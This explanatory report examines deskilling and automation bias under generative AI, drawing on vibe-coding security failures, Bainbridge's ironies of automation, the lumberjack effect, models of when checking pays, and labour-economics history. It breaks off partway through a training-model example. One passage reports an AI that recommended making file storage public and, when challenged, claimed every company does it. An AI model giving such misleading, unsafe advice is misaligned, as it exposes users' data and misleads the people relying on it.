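# Deskilling and automation bias as tools grow more capable

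## What deskilling and automation bias mean

Deskilling is a decline in human skill, or in the demand for it, when machines take over part of the work. Automation bias is a tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants. Worries about deskilling go back to the factory machinery of the late nineteenth century, and research on automation bias grew out of aviation in the 1990s. Generative AI, which produces text, code, images or other work on request, has revived interest in both subjects because it lets people with little training produce work that looks finished. It is an open question whether generative AI causes loss of skill or uncritical acceptance in a way that earlier technologies did not, and people who argue about it often mean different things by the same words.

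Every's *I Vibe Coded a Security Risk* is a first-hand account of the problem by a writer without a technical background. She built an app called Tastemaker, which stores passages a reader admires and derives a style guide from them. She "vibe coded" it, describing what she wanted to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and running the code that came back. Then she wanted a connector so that other people's AI agents could fetch their style guides directly. She asked an experienced engineer about the risks in general, passed his answer to Claude with an instruction to do the safe version, checked that the result worked and put it live. Later she had a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, review the code, and it found a registration route that anyone on the internet could use. She shut the connector down immediately. She reports no evidence that anyone reached user data.

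She was not simply careless, since she had consulted an expert and run a test. But the test only checked whether an agent could connect. A security engineer would have tried to connect without authorization, and she did not know enough to think of that.

Others have found the same kind of flaw in many apps. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) independently confirmed that several apps were exposed, including one with internal financial information from a Brazilian bank. In Indie Hackers' *Vibe coding has a security problem*, a founder who could not program left his product's secret keys where users could read them, and he closed the app after attackers exploited this and other holes. TechRadar's *Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps exposing thousands of users* cites a scan that found critical flaws in 170 of 1,645 apps, about one in ten, built on the vibe-coding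 platform Lovable. These reports show that the flaw is common, but they can't show that AI made software worse, because there is no matching figure for apps that professionals wrote by hand.

These cases share two features, finished-looking output and hidden defects. Finished-looking output is work that looks competent, whether or not it is sound. A hidden defect is a flaw that ordinary inspection of the surface does not reveal. One app in the TechRadar report had a normal-looking interface, but its access rule was backwards, so it turned away users who had logged in and admitted strangers.

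### Three things people call deskilling

*Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) defines deskilling as a reduction in the skill a task requires, and in the next sentence uses the word for the erosion of doctors' clinical reasoning. These are separate changes, one in the job and one in the person, and either can happen without the other.

Skill loss means that a person who once could do a task becomes worse at doing it unaided. The standard recent example comes from Polish endoscopists, whom Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes. After they began using software that flags precancerous growths, they found such growths in a smaller share of the examinations they did without it. Every one of them had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had certainly acquired the skill, and on days without the software the job demanded as much of them as ever. (The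 comparison is between two periods, and one of its own researchers wants more studies before anyone calls the effect confirmed.)

Failure to acquire skill means a learner who relies on a tool never gains an ability that earlier learners gained. In a trial at Anthropic that Scientific American also reports, software engineers who used an AI assistant for a coding task did worse on a later quiz about it than engineers who worked without one. The task was meant to teach them the material, so they had not lost a skill they already had, and no employer had simplified their jobs. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, calls this "borrowing skills from the AI". The trial gave one quiz after one task, so it doesn't show how such reliance affects skill over a career.

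Job deskilling means that a job changes so that it needs less skill, whether or not the people who held it lose any ability. Suppose a client who used to commission articles from a freelance writer now pays her a lower rate to approve machine drafts. She learned her trade long ago and writes as well as she did last year, but her job has changed. *From Producing to Validating* (2026), a position paper, argues that generative AI is reorganising freelance work in this way. The idea has a long history in the study of labour, where discussions usually start with Harry Braverman's thesis that employers strip skill out of jobs to control and cheapen them. But approving work does not necessarily take less skill than producing it. With Tastemaker, checking the connector took a good deal of engineering skill, although producing it took none.

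Medical writers use their own terms for some of these ideas. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing three together: deskilling, which this report calls skill loss; never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill; and mis-skilling, learning a distorted version of a skill from a machine's mistakes. The paper adds that expertise is uneven. A doctor with decades of practice may be a beginner with a condition she has hardly ever seen, so experienced doctors can also fail to acquire skills.

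Never-skilling is also the hardest of the three to detect. *AI as Teammate* (2026) conjectures that a skill that never formed will not show up as deterioration in assessments that assume prior competence, and it acknowledges that there is still no direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees. Measuring unaided performance, or how well a person does the task without the tool, would reveal both never-skilling and skill loss, but not job deskilling. A low score matters in practice only if the tool will sometimes be missing or wrong.

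The Tastemaker case fits none of these definitions well. Its author had no security skills to lose, and earlier generations of writers never acquired any either. It would be job deskilling if a company gave such work to writers instead of engineers, but she was working on her own project. The problem was that she accepted the output.

### Automation bias, complacency and justified reliance

Automation bias takes two forms. In what researchers call a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as when software marks a harmless shadow on a scan and the radiologist agrees that it is a tumour. In an omission error, a person misses something the software failed to flag, as when it leaves a real tumour unmarked and the radiologist passes over it. The open registration route was an omission error, because Claude's checks did not flag it and the user took that to mean there was no problem.

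Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than the risk of its failure justifies. A plant operator who stops looking at a gauge because the alarm has always worked is complacent even in a year when nothing breaks. A doctor who studies a machine's recommendation closely, doubts it, and follows it anyway shows automation bias without complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues use "automation bias" only for wrong advice and treat missing advice as a matter of complacency. The broader usage, which covers both, is preferable here because people can miss an unflagged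 error for reasons other than inattention. The Tastemaker author, for example, was attentive enough but did not know where to look.

How much monitoring a system needs depends on how it divides the work between the person and the machine. A backstop aid, such as automatic emergency braking in a car, leaves the task to the person and acts only when the person errs. Partial automation does the task continuously while a person supervises and must be ready to take over. Complacency is mainly a danger of partial automation because the person is left only with supervising, and the theory of supervising automation starts from the premise that people supervise badly.

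Relying on machines can still be rational. Suppose a tool is right in 95 cases out of 100, its user is right in 80 when working alone, and she cannot tell which cases the tool gets wrong. If she always follows it, she makes 5 errors. If she overrides it in 20 cases picked roughly at random, she should expect about 8. Always following the tool is the better policy, so the 5 wrong answers she accepts are not evidence of bias. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a stricter standard, on which reliance is appropriate only if people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. By that standard, she is merely complying. Both standards are useful, since the first concerns how much weight she should give the tool, given what she knows, and the second concerns whether she has the skill to do better.

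The arithmetic also works only if one number can describe the tool's reliability, which is often not the case with generative AI. Claude was reliable enough at making a connector connect, but its user extended that confidence to security, where she had no grounds for it. This is partly why *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls appropriate reliance more complex to measure than reliance. The wave of experiments that began around 2020 mostly used systems that predict a single label, which is either right or wrong, whereas an app can be right in one respect and dangerously wrong in another.

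People also err by trusting machines too little. In the 1990s, Parasuraman and Riley set out a vocabulary for how people use automation, in which "disuse" means relying on it too little and "misuse" means relying on it too much. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering quiz questions with AI help missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to be helped, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had started out right. The rate at which they were misled rose above 10 per cent when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

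Automation bias is easily mistaken for deskilling. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters, cites as evidence of deskilling a team that got inappropriate rankings of candidates after using an AI-written ranking scheme without reviewing it. Those recruiters may have been able to spot the faults if they had looked. Other recruiters in the study seemed to fear parts of the job they had handed over, or to feel unable to do them, which is closer to skill loss. Some used AI to learn new skills.

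### Tool or agent

Tool framing describes a system as an instrument that someone uses, while agent framing describes it as an actor that does things itself. The same event can be reported as "She built the connector with Claude" (tool framing) or "Claude built the connector" (agent framing). Futurism's *Vibe Coded Apps Are Spilling Users' Personal Information* reports that when researchers found thousands of exposed apps, Lovable replied that configuration is "ultimately the creator's responsibility". This is tool framing, and it puts the fault with the customer. The founder of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, used agent framing when he announced that he had written no code and that "AI made it a reality". *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, recounts this announcement and how Wiz got into his entire database within minutes.

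The framing may also affect how carefully people check. The Tastemaker author thought of herself as supervising and assumed that somebody had dealt with the questions she did not know to ask, although the only other party was Claude.

### Three rival answers

On one view, losing skills to technology is nothing new, and skill shifts to other tasks. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* notes that gunpowder made archers obsolete and the printing press did the same to copyists, and few people regret either. Skill loss from software also predates generative AI. Scientific American describes accountants who, after more than a decade of using an automated accounting system, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks without it. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes a possible future in which a doctor's core competence shifts from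 memorising to validating and overseeing machine output. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* is broadly hopeful about medicine but raises concerns about early-career doctors. Their training is the weak point of this view, which depends on people being able to learn to validate work without first learning to produce it. Nobody has shown that they can in general.

The opposing view holds that something has changed, because the output now hides the user's lack of skill. Beginners' work used to look amateurish, which warned both them and their customers. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) applies this idea to whole organisations, arguing that if junior staff never do the work that builds judgment, the gap stays hidden until a truly novel problem requires judgment that nobody there has had to develop. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, who studied the accountants, considers the technology new for a different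 reason, which is that it automates thinking and interpretation, while satellite navigation automated only route-finding. That could be true even if the output hid nothing. One objection to the first argument is that another machine may detect a defect the user can't see. GPT-5.6 Sol found the open route without an engineer's help, although somebody had to think of asking it.

A third group thinks the tool matters less than the training, incentives and work design around it. *The VibeSec Reckoning* (Koul, Moss and colleagues, 2026) describes a team at the software consultancy Thoughtworks that took over a prototype marketing staff had built with AI. The AI recommended making the prototype's file storage public and, when challenged, replied that every company does it. The team refused and got a secure alternative. They now back up human judgment with automated checks that block unsafe code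 before release. *From Producing to Validating* makes a similar point when it contrasts freelancers with employees, who have access to mentoring and support in using AI. However, the people who challenged the AI at Thoughtworks were AI engineers, so the example also suggests that skill matters, and good work design may consist largely of keeping skilled people available.

All of these views could be partly right, but they predict different things. If skill only shifts from doing a task to checking it, people should get worse at the task they hand over and better at checking it, without overall results getting worse. If the problem is that polished output hides errors, people should catch fewer errors as output looks more polished, even when the number of errors stays the same, and novices should suffer most. If the harm depends on how work is designed, the same tool should do harm in one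 workplace and none in another.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can explain how an effect might arise and where to look for it, but not how large it is. Labour records cover whole economies over decades and are the natural place to look for job deskilling, but wages and job titles reveal little about what a person can still do unaided. Jacob Sherson, who directs the Center for Hybrid Intelligence at Aarhus University, expects deskilling to be "visible only in hindsight", as Communications of the ACM reports. If he is right, the histories of welding and of driving aids are valuable because we can already look back on them, though they may not be good analogies for more capable tools.

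Controlled experiments provide the best evidence of cause, but they usually last about an hour and participants have little at stake. Studies of AI in workplaces have real stakes and run for months, but firms and workers often choose whether to adopt the tool, which makes the comparison less reliable. Experiments on blame can isolate the effect of a single word, such as "agent", on how people judge an invented case. Statutes and court decisions determine who is legally responsible for real damage, but that may not be whoever could have prevented it.

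## Why a tool that delivers finished work might change the effect

The classic theory of what automation does to skill comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants such as chemical works and power stations. The usual aim of automating these plants was to take as much work as possible away from the human operator. Bainbridge argued that automation might instead make the operator more important.

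### What automation leaves for the operator

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that the designer of a plant may regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. Usually the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

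Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator changes a setting with few actions and the process moves smoothly to its new level, whereas a novice overshoots and the process swings back and forth around the target. An expert who has only watched for a long time may control the plant like a novice. But operators take over only when something is wrong, which is when the job demands more skill than usual.

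An operator who takes over also has to work out what is wrong. People recall knowledge easily if they use it often, and the knowledge needed for diagnosis develops only through use and feedback, so classroom lessons are a poor substitute. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to step in suddenly must act without that preparation.

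Watching is no easier, because even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to something that hardly ever changes. The plant therefore needs an alarm, and somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A deeper problem is that the company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than the operator does, so he can't check them one by one. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge called an impossible task.

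She also worried about the next generation of operators. The people watching the automated plants of her day had once run plants by hand, and the new systems depended on skills that these operators could lose and their successors might never acquire. Her "final irony" was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the most spending on training, because operators no longer learn the skills on the job.

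The paper argues from a few small studies and doesn't estimate how large any of these effects are. Part of the argument also depends on the plant setting, where operators might have minutes or seconds to act. She thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed, and someone who asks a chatbot for a contract can take all afternoon to read it.

Her point about checking carries over better. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) takes it up, describing users who have moved from producing work to evaluating it, often with little of the context they need, while the tools produce more than anyone can evaluate properly. These users are worse off than the plant operator in one respect. An alarm usually alerts him to a hard case, but the person reading the contract sees sound and unsound clauses in the same confident prose.

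### Four stages and the lumberjack effect

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a way to describe how much of a task is automated. They divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A tenant who wants her deposit back, for example, has to find the lease and the relevant rules, work out whether the landlord's deductions are lawful, decide how much to claim, and write the letter. A search engine helps her gather information, and a program that explains the lease would help with the analysis. A system has a higher degree of automation if it covers more stages or does more of the work within one.

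The "lumberjack effect" is the prediction that as the degree of automation rises, results get better while the system works and worse when it fails. The name comes from the idea that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls.

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation on the same task. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The experiments measured very different things, such as the time to find a fault or the accuracy of a decision, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment and tested whether the ranking rose or fell with the degree of automation. On its scale, 1 means performance always improved with more automation, −1 means it always got worse, and 0 means there was no pattern.

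Routine performance averaged 0.51 across 16 experiments. When the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, performance averaged −0.34 across nine experiments. People's awareness of the situation also declined, at −0.29. The trade-off looked steepest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that tested this change, the averages were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. The −0.90 must come from very few experiments, since only nine of the 18 measured manual performance after a breakdown. The proposed explanation is that people stay aware of the situation when they choose the action themselves.

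Rankings also discard the size of an effect, so these numbers don't show how much worse people became. They also aren't evidence of skill loss, because a laboratory session is too short for a skill to fade. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) distinguishes three people who are easy to confuse: an expert who has not been following the current situation, a reviewer who defers to the machine, and a reviewer whose competence has declined. The breakdown experiments are mostly about the first.

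It is also unclear how well the effect holds among professionals. In Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator used a computerised procedure system, either manually or at one of three higher degrees of automation. More automation did not make them worse at handling faults such as a valve that failed to close, and on the researchers' measure it improved their awareness.

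Wickens and colleagues replied that the broken valve was part of the plant and that the procedure system kept working. An assistant that works may well help people deal with a broken valve. The lumberjack effect concerns what they do when the assistant breaks down or recommends the wrong step. The study also didn't measure routine performance, and its eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference. This is a good reply, but it only removes a counterexample. Wickens and colleagues concede that their own meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex real-world settings, and they call how far the effect extends to such settings an open issue.

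### Generative AI outside the tested conditions

The tenant can now describe her dispute to a chatbot and get back a finished letter without going through any of the stages herself. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, argue that this form of automation is unprecedented because generative AI covers all four stages at once, for people with no training, in any subject, and nearly a billion people use it. They write that the classical effects were found only in trained operators working in bounded domains. They call it "an open empirical question" whether those effects persist, intensify or change into something else under the new conditions.

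Their account slightly oversimplifies the older research. Of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, 14 used students and only three used experts. Most of the "trained operators" had just practised an experimental task for a while before the session started. But they had still practised a single task with known limits, so the contrast with the tenant holds.

The question is open. The effect might persist, because a tool that decides and writes is well past the point where the trade-off looked steepest. It might intensify, because the students could at least attempt the task by hand when the machine stopped, while the tenant may have no idea how to argue her case. Or the old measure may not apply to her, because she could not write such a letter before, so her unaided performance cannot get worse. For her, the important questions are whether she notices a mistake in the letter and whether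 she learns anything she could use in the next dispute. The experiments on breakdowns don't help much with either, since a chatbot that has the law wrong still produces a letter that looks like any other.

She also chooses how much of the task to hand over. She could ask only what one clause means and decide for herself what to claim. Two people using the same product may therefore work at quite different degrees of automation, so it is risky to treat "using generative AI" as a single condition.

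### How a more accurate tool can let more errors through

A tool that makes fewer errors than its predecessor can still leave more of them in the finished work if its user catches a smaller share. In a hypothetical example, tool A makes an error in 10 of every 100 jobs and its user catches 80 per cent of them, so she misses 2. Tool B makes an error in only 4 of every 100 jobs. If she still catches 80 per cent, she misses fewer than one on average. If she catches half, she misses 2, as she did with tool A. If she catches less than half, she misses more than she did with tool A, and at 25 per cent she misses 3.

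To put this generally, let a be the error rate of the old tool, b the error rate of the new one, and p the share of the old tool's errors that the user catches. The results are equally good when she catches this share of the new tool's errors:

break-even catch rate = 1 − (a ÷ b) × (1 − p)

With the numbers above, this is 1 − 2.5 × 0.2, or 50 per cent. If the result is zero or less, the new tool is at least as good even if nobody checks it. Here, that means making no more than 2 errors in 100 jobs. The danger is therefore in a middle range, where a tool is good enough that people check it less carefully but still makes too many errors to go unchecked.

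The formula gives all errors equal weight. If each of B's errors does twice as much damage as one of A's, the break-even rate rises to 75 per cent.

A falling catch rate also doesn't prove that the user has become careless or lost skill. Suppose 8 of Tool A's 10 errors are obvious and 2 are subtle, and she catches only the obvious ones. Tool B eliminates 6 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. She now catches 2 errors out of 4, so her catch rate has dropped from 80 to 50 per cent even though she checks as well as before. Blaming complacency requires evidence that she misses errors she would once have caught. Later experiments test whether people put in less effort when the AI is better.

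### When checking stops paying

Checking takes time, and the example so far has treated it as free. A check is worth making only if

error rate × catch rate × loss from an error > cost of the check

Suppose that Tool A makes an error in 10% of jobs and Tool B in 4%, that an error costs £100 if it gets through, and that a check costs £5 and catches 80% of errors. A check saves £8 on average with Tool A (0.10 × 0.8 × £100) but only £3.20 with Tool B, so a sensible user who moves from A to B will stop checking. Over 100 jobs, the number of errors that get through doubles from two to four, but her total cost falls from £700 (£500 for checking and £200 for errors) to £400.

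She relied on the tool exactly as much as it deserves, so this isn't automation bias. But the conclusion depends on who pays for the errors. If her customers do, their losses double from £200 to £400, while she keeps all the savings on checking.

She has also stopped practising. Suppose that after a year without checking she would catch only 25 per cent of errors, and that an update then makes Tool B as unreliable as Tool A was. With her old skill a check would be worth £8, and she would start checking again. With her present skill it is worth £2.50, so she still doesn't check, and 10 errors in every 100 jobs get through. Each decision not to check made sense when she made it, but together they weakened the skill she needed when the tool got worse.

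Gan and Gan model this more fully for an organisation whose staff check work alongside an automated checker. In their model, staff skill helps to find errors even while the checker is working. The better the checker gets, the fewer additional errors extra skill would find, so the organisation spends less on maintaining that skill. In their numerical illustration, an organisation with the best checker detects 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8 per cent for one with the weakest. But the organisation with the best checker keeps up no routine practice, and when the checker first fails, it detects 21.5 per cent of errors, compared with 75 per cent for the organisation with the weakest.

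The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and accept it, so the reserve can disappear without anyone being complacent. The percentages come from assumed values, not measurements of any real organisation. The gap also closes to 6 points within ten periods, because the organisation starts rebuilding its skill at once. A better checker does not always make skill less valuable, because the two reinforce each other over some range if the organisation tolerates very few false alarms.

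By contrast, an economic model in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) predicts that workers will need to know more as automation spreads, because they have to verify and correct the AI's work, a burden termed the "validation tax". The same model predicts the opposite when a firm uses AI to assist workers instead of automating their tasks. The two models are compatible, since the first describes what people may choose to do and the second describes what they would need to know if they verified everything. Workers who skip the checks can do without that knowledge, at least until something goes wrong.

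### Five questions for comparing technologies

The share of errors that people catch, the effort a check takes and the harm an error does all depend on the technology and on who is using it. The same five questions can be used to compare a welding torch, a lane-keeping system and a chatbot.

1. Is the defect visible? A user can catch a visible defect cheaply and with little skill. Bainbridge thought that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until the fault is beyond control.
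2. Does a test exist that does not depend on the user's skill? An inspector can X-ray a weld whose surface looks perfect. A test like this keeps working after the user's own ability has declined, provided that somebody thinks to run it.
3. How soon does failure show? Operators who control a process by hand often see the result within seconds and correct their own mistakes. If a failure takes years to appear, nobody learns from it in the meantime, and the same error may be sitting in hundreds of other jobs.
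4. Did the user have training in the task? Training determines how many errors she can catch at the start. It also determines whether she has a skill to lose or only one that she may never acquire.
5. Does the person still do part of the task? If so, the work itself provides some practice. If not, the practice has to come from somewhere else.

One good answer can make up for several bad ones, so the answers don't add up to a score. The Tastemaker connector did badly on every question except the second, where it did well because another AI model could find the flaw without relying on the author's skill.

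### Is it a loss if nobody needs the skill?

One might argue that losing the ability to write or check contracts doesn't matter if that skill has become as obsolete as archery.

This is right when the tool, left unchecked, does better than a careful user did with the old tool, when it will be there whenever people need it, and when they don't need the skill for anything else. Archery meets these conditions, since nobody has to know how to shoot a bow to tell whether a gun has fired.

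The record of earlier mental aids is also fairly encouraging. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which using calculators improved pupils' skills. It also cites a meta-analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Neither finding quite settles the matter, because pupils in a classroom are normally learning arithmetic as well as using the calculator, and older people with good cognitive health may be more likely to use technology.

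Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might have a different effect because earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts, while generative AI does the composing too. They present this as a hypothesis with weak early support. *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a theoretical review which suggests that handing tasks to AI can erode specific learned skills, while basic abilities are probably more resilient. If so, the broader fears about human intelligence are overdone, but people could still lose the specific skills they need to tell whether the AI is wrong.

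The objection most often fails because a skill that is no longer needed to produce work can still be needed to check it. The tenant no longer has to write legal letters, but some legal knowledge would help her notice if the chatbot cited a rule that doesn't exist.

The objection also fails when people need the skill rarely but urgently. An organisation can't wait until the emergency to retrain its staff, because errors get through while they are learning. In an example from Gan and Gan, new training takes four periods to have any effect and staff lose 10 per cent of their skill in each period. To have enough skill until the training takes effect, the organisation has to start with about 37 per cent more than it needs.

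Finally, the person who decides whether to keep a skill may lose nothing when it goes, even if somebody else is seriously harmed. In another of their illustrations, the automated checker is unavailable a fifth of the time. The organisation spends nothing on human skill unless it bears at least 6.1 per cent of the harm that errors cause, or 3.4 per cent if interruptions tend to last. An organisation that bears less would sincerely say that it does not need the skill.

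Even then, people need not go back to doing the old job. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or giving them a simulator. In the United States, reactor operators must now work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. Such practice can be cheap. In Gan and Gan's numerical illustration, an organisation that bears all of the harm can keep enough skill to detect half of all errors during any interruption. This adds nothing to its costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15 per cent with the best one. Gan and Gan also cite medical research in which deliberate practice on simulators taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training did. It is less certain that exercises can reproduce the variety of cases that ordinary work supplied, and they think organisations will have to find that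 out task by task.

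## What economic records and models say about the demand for skill

The operators in Bainbridge's plants got out of practice because nobody had planned for them to practise. Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, thought that employers took skill out of jobs on purpose. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he argues that they use machinery to separate the planning of work from its execution, so that managers and engineers do the planning and everyone else follows instructions.

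Braverman saw two advantages for employers in splitting up a job. Workers who don't understand the whole job have less say over how fast it goes. Employers also save money because, as Charles Babbage explained in the 1830s, they have to pay skilled wages only for the parts that need skill.

### Braverman and his critics

One of Braverman's examples was the numerically controlled machine tool, which cuts metal by following coded instructions. A machinist used to read the drawing, plan the cuts and make them. With numerical control, a programmer in an office could plan the cuts while the machinist loaded the metal and watched the machine.

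David Noble's history of these machines, *Forces of Production* (1984), describes an alternative called record-playback. The machine recorded a machinist's movements as he made the first part by hand, then repeated them. This kept the planning on the shop floor. Noble argued that numerical control won partly because managers and engineers did not want to depend on machinists. But the US Air Force, which paid for much of the development, wanted complicated aircraft parts that were very hard to cut by hand, so control over workers can't have been the only attraction. Noble's account supports Braverman's view of the motives. It also suggests that job deskilling was a choice, since the same machine could have been automated in a way that used the machinist's skill.

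Paul Adler, a management scholar, disagreed with Braverman. He thought that automation more often raises the skill a job needs than lowers it, because the people who run expensive equipment become responsible for more of the process and have to understand it.

The sociologist Kenneth Spenner reviewed the evidence on skill requirements in 1983 and 1985 and found that results varied with the type of study. Case studies of single trades tended to find that skill requirements had fallen, while studies of the whole workforce found little net change or a slight rise. Both can be true, because skill requirements can fall in one trade while skilled jobs multiply elsewhere. Spenner also distinguished a job's complexity from the worker's control over it. A job can become more complex while the worker loses control, in which case Adler and Braverman would both be partly right.

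### What the first factories did to skill

The best early data come from an 1899 US Department of Labor report. Its investigators listed the separate operations needed to make each of 672 products, first by the old hand methods and then by the factory methods that had replaced them. They recorded who did each operation, how long it took, what it paid and whether the factory used powered machinery.

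The economic historians Jeremy Atack, Robert Margo and Paul Rhode digitised this study and matched the hand operations to the factory ones. They found that factories had mechanised about half of the operations, and that powered machinery accounted for only a quarter to a third of the time factories saved. Much of the rest came from dividing the work more finely and producing in larger volumes. Factories also relied more on less skilled workers, and the division of labour seems to have contributed more to this than the machines did. That fits Braverman's argument quite well, since managers decide how to divide the work. However, factories also created operations that had no equivalent in a craftsman's shop, such as running the steam engine.

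James Bessen, an economist who studied the textile mills of New England, found that narrower jobs could still take a lot of learning. Over the nineteenth century, an American weaver's hourly output of coarse cloth rose about fiftyfold. The power loom took over most of the hand weaver's work, and the weaver now watched several looms, noticed broken threads and restarted the machine quickly. Payroll records from Lowell, Massachusetts, show that new weavers took months to reach full speed. When one mill assigned its weavers three looms instead of two in 1842, even experienced weavers were slower on each loom until they adjusted.

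The mill workers learned to supervise machines, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that people will become good at checking AI output. But weavers learned from quick feedback, since a broken thread is visible and a weaver who misses one finds out within minutes. People don't get that feedback when they miss an open registration route in an app.

### Automating the easy tasks or the expert ones

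Economists have tried to explain why the same kind of automation helps some workers and harms others. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) starts with accounting clerks and inventory clerks, two occupations that computers transformed after 1980. Both did a lot of routine work that software could take over, so most theories would predict similar results for them.

Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

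The explanation depends on which tasks computers left for people to do. An accounting clerk might spend 30 hours a week recording transactions and reconciling bank statements, and 10 hours deciding how to handle unusual cases. (The hours are invented.) Once software does the recording and reconciling, she can spend the whole week on unusual cases, so her expertise produces more and her pay rises. But someone who was good at recording transactions and bad at unusual cases can no longer do the job, and fewer people work in the occupation.

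Computers took over the inventory clerk's routine tasks that required expertise, such as calculating prices and checking stock against specifications. The remaining tasks were counting and shelving, which almost anyone can do, so more people could enter the occupation, and pay fell. Autor and Thompson (2026) write in *Beyond Job Displacement* that the effects of automation depend "not only on how many tasks are automated, but which".

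Autor and Thompson tested the idea by comparing official descriptions of the tasks in 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018. They scored each task's expertise by its vocabulary, on the theory that specialised work uses words that are rare in ordinary English and belong to a recognisable field. Pay tended to fall and employment to rise in occupations that lost expert tasks, while pay tended to rise and employment to fall in those that lost inexpert tasks. They also predicted how each occupation's tasks would change from the routine tasks it contained in 1977, before most of the automation happened, and found the same pattern for pay and employment.

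The key assumption is that an occupation is a bundle, so each worker has to do all the tasks the machine can't do. If an employer can split the bundle, as employers did in Braverman's account, the accounting clerk's easy and hard tasks may go to different people and the prediction no longer holds. The model also assumes that when an occupation becomes more productive, customers buy enough extra output to raise its share of the economy. If demand is limited, the number of accounting clerks could have fallen simply because each completed more work. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this as a plausible alternative.

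These records show job deskilling in one occupation and the opposite in another. They don't show whether any clerk lost a skill, since the clerks earning the lower wage in 2018 were mostly different people from the earlier ones.

The model also doesn't predict which kind of task generative AI will take over. A program that drafts contracts may remove the easy part of a senior lawyer's job and the hardest part of a paralegal's. More hopefully, new kinds of work may also appear. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) find in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that new kinds of work have historically generated new forms of expertise that earned a premium, and that this has offset some of the losses from automation.

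### When routine work pays for training

Autor and Thompson treat the supply of expertise as fixed. Under that assumption, experts benefit from losing their easy tasks. But beginners usually start with the easy tasks, and often do them in exchange for training.

*Training in the Age of AI*, by Garicano and Rayo, models this bargain. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), the model assumes that a junior can't afford to buy training and can't credibly promise to pay for it later. Instead, she pays by working for less than her work is worth. If AI does the routine work almost for free, she can no longer pay for training this way.

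AI has a second effect that pushes the other way. It makes highly trained people more productive, so there is more to gain from training. The outcome depends on a ratio:

expertise leverage ratio = output of a fully trained graduate ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

If the ratio is above e (about 2.718), the career is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. If the ratio is below e, the training gets shorter, and further progress in AI can end it altogether.

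A simplified version with invented figures shows where e comes from. Suppose a trained lawyer produces £120,000 of work a year, a junior works unpaid while she trains, and everyone discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. The junior can leave at any time and sell what she has learned so far. To keep her, the firm has to teach her slowly enough that finishing the training is always worth at least as much as leaving. Her output can therefore grow by 10 per cent a year until it reaches £120,000.

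The firm now has to choose how much to teach her at the start. If it teaches her a lot, she is productive at once but soon finishes. If it teaches her little, she stays for a long time but produces little. Because her output grows as fast as the firm discounts it, each year of training is worth the same to the firm in today's money:

value to the firm = years of training × output in the first year

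This is greatest when she starts at £120,000 ÷ e, or about £44,000, and trains for 10 years. The firm then gets about £441,000.

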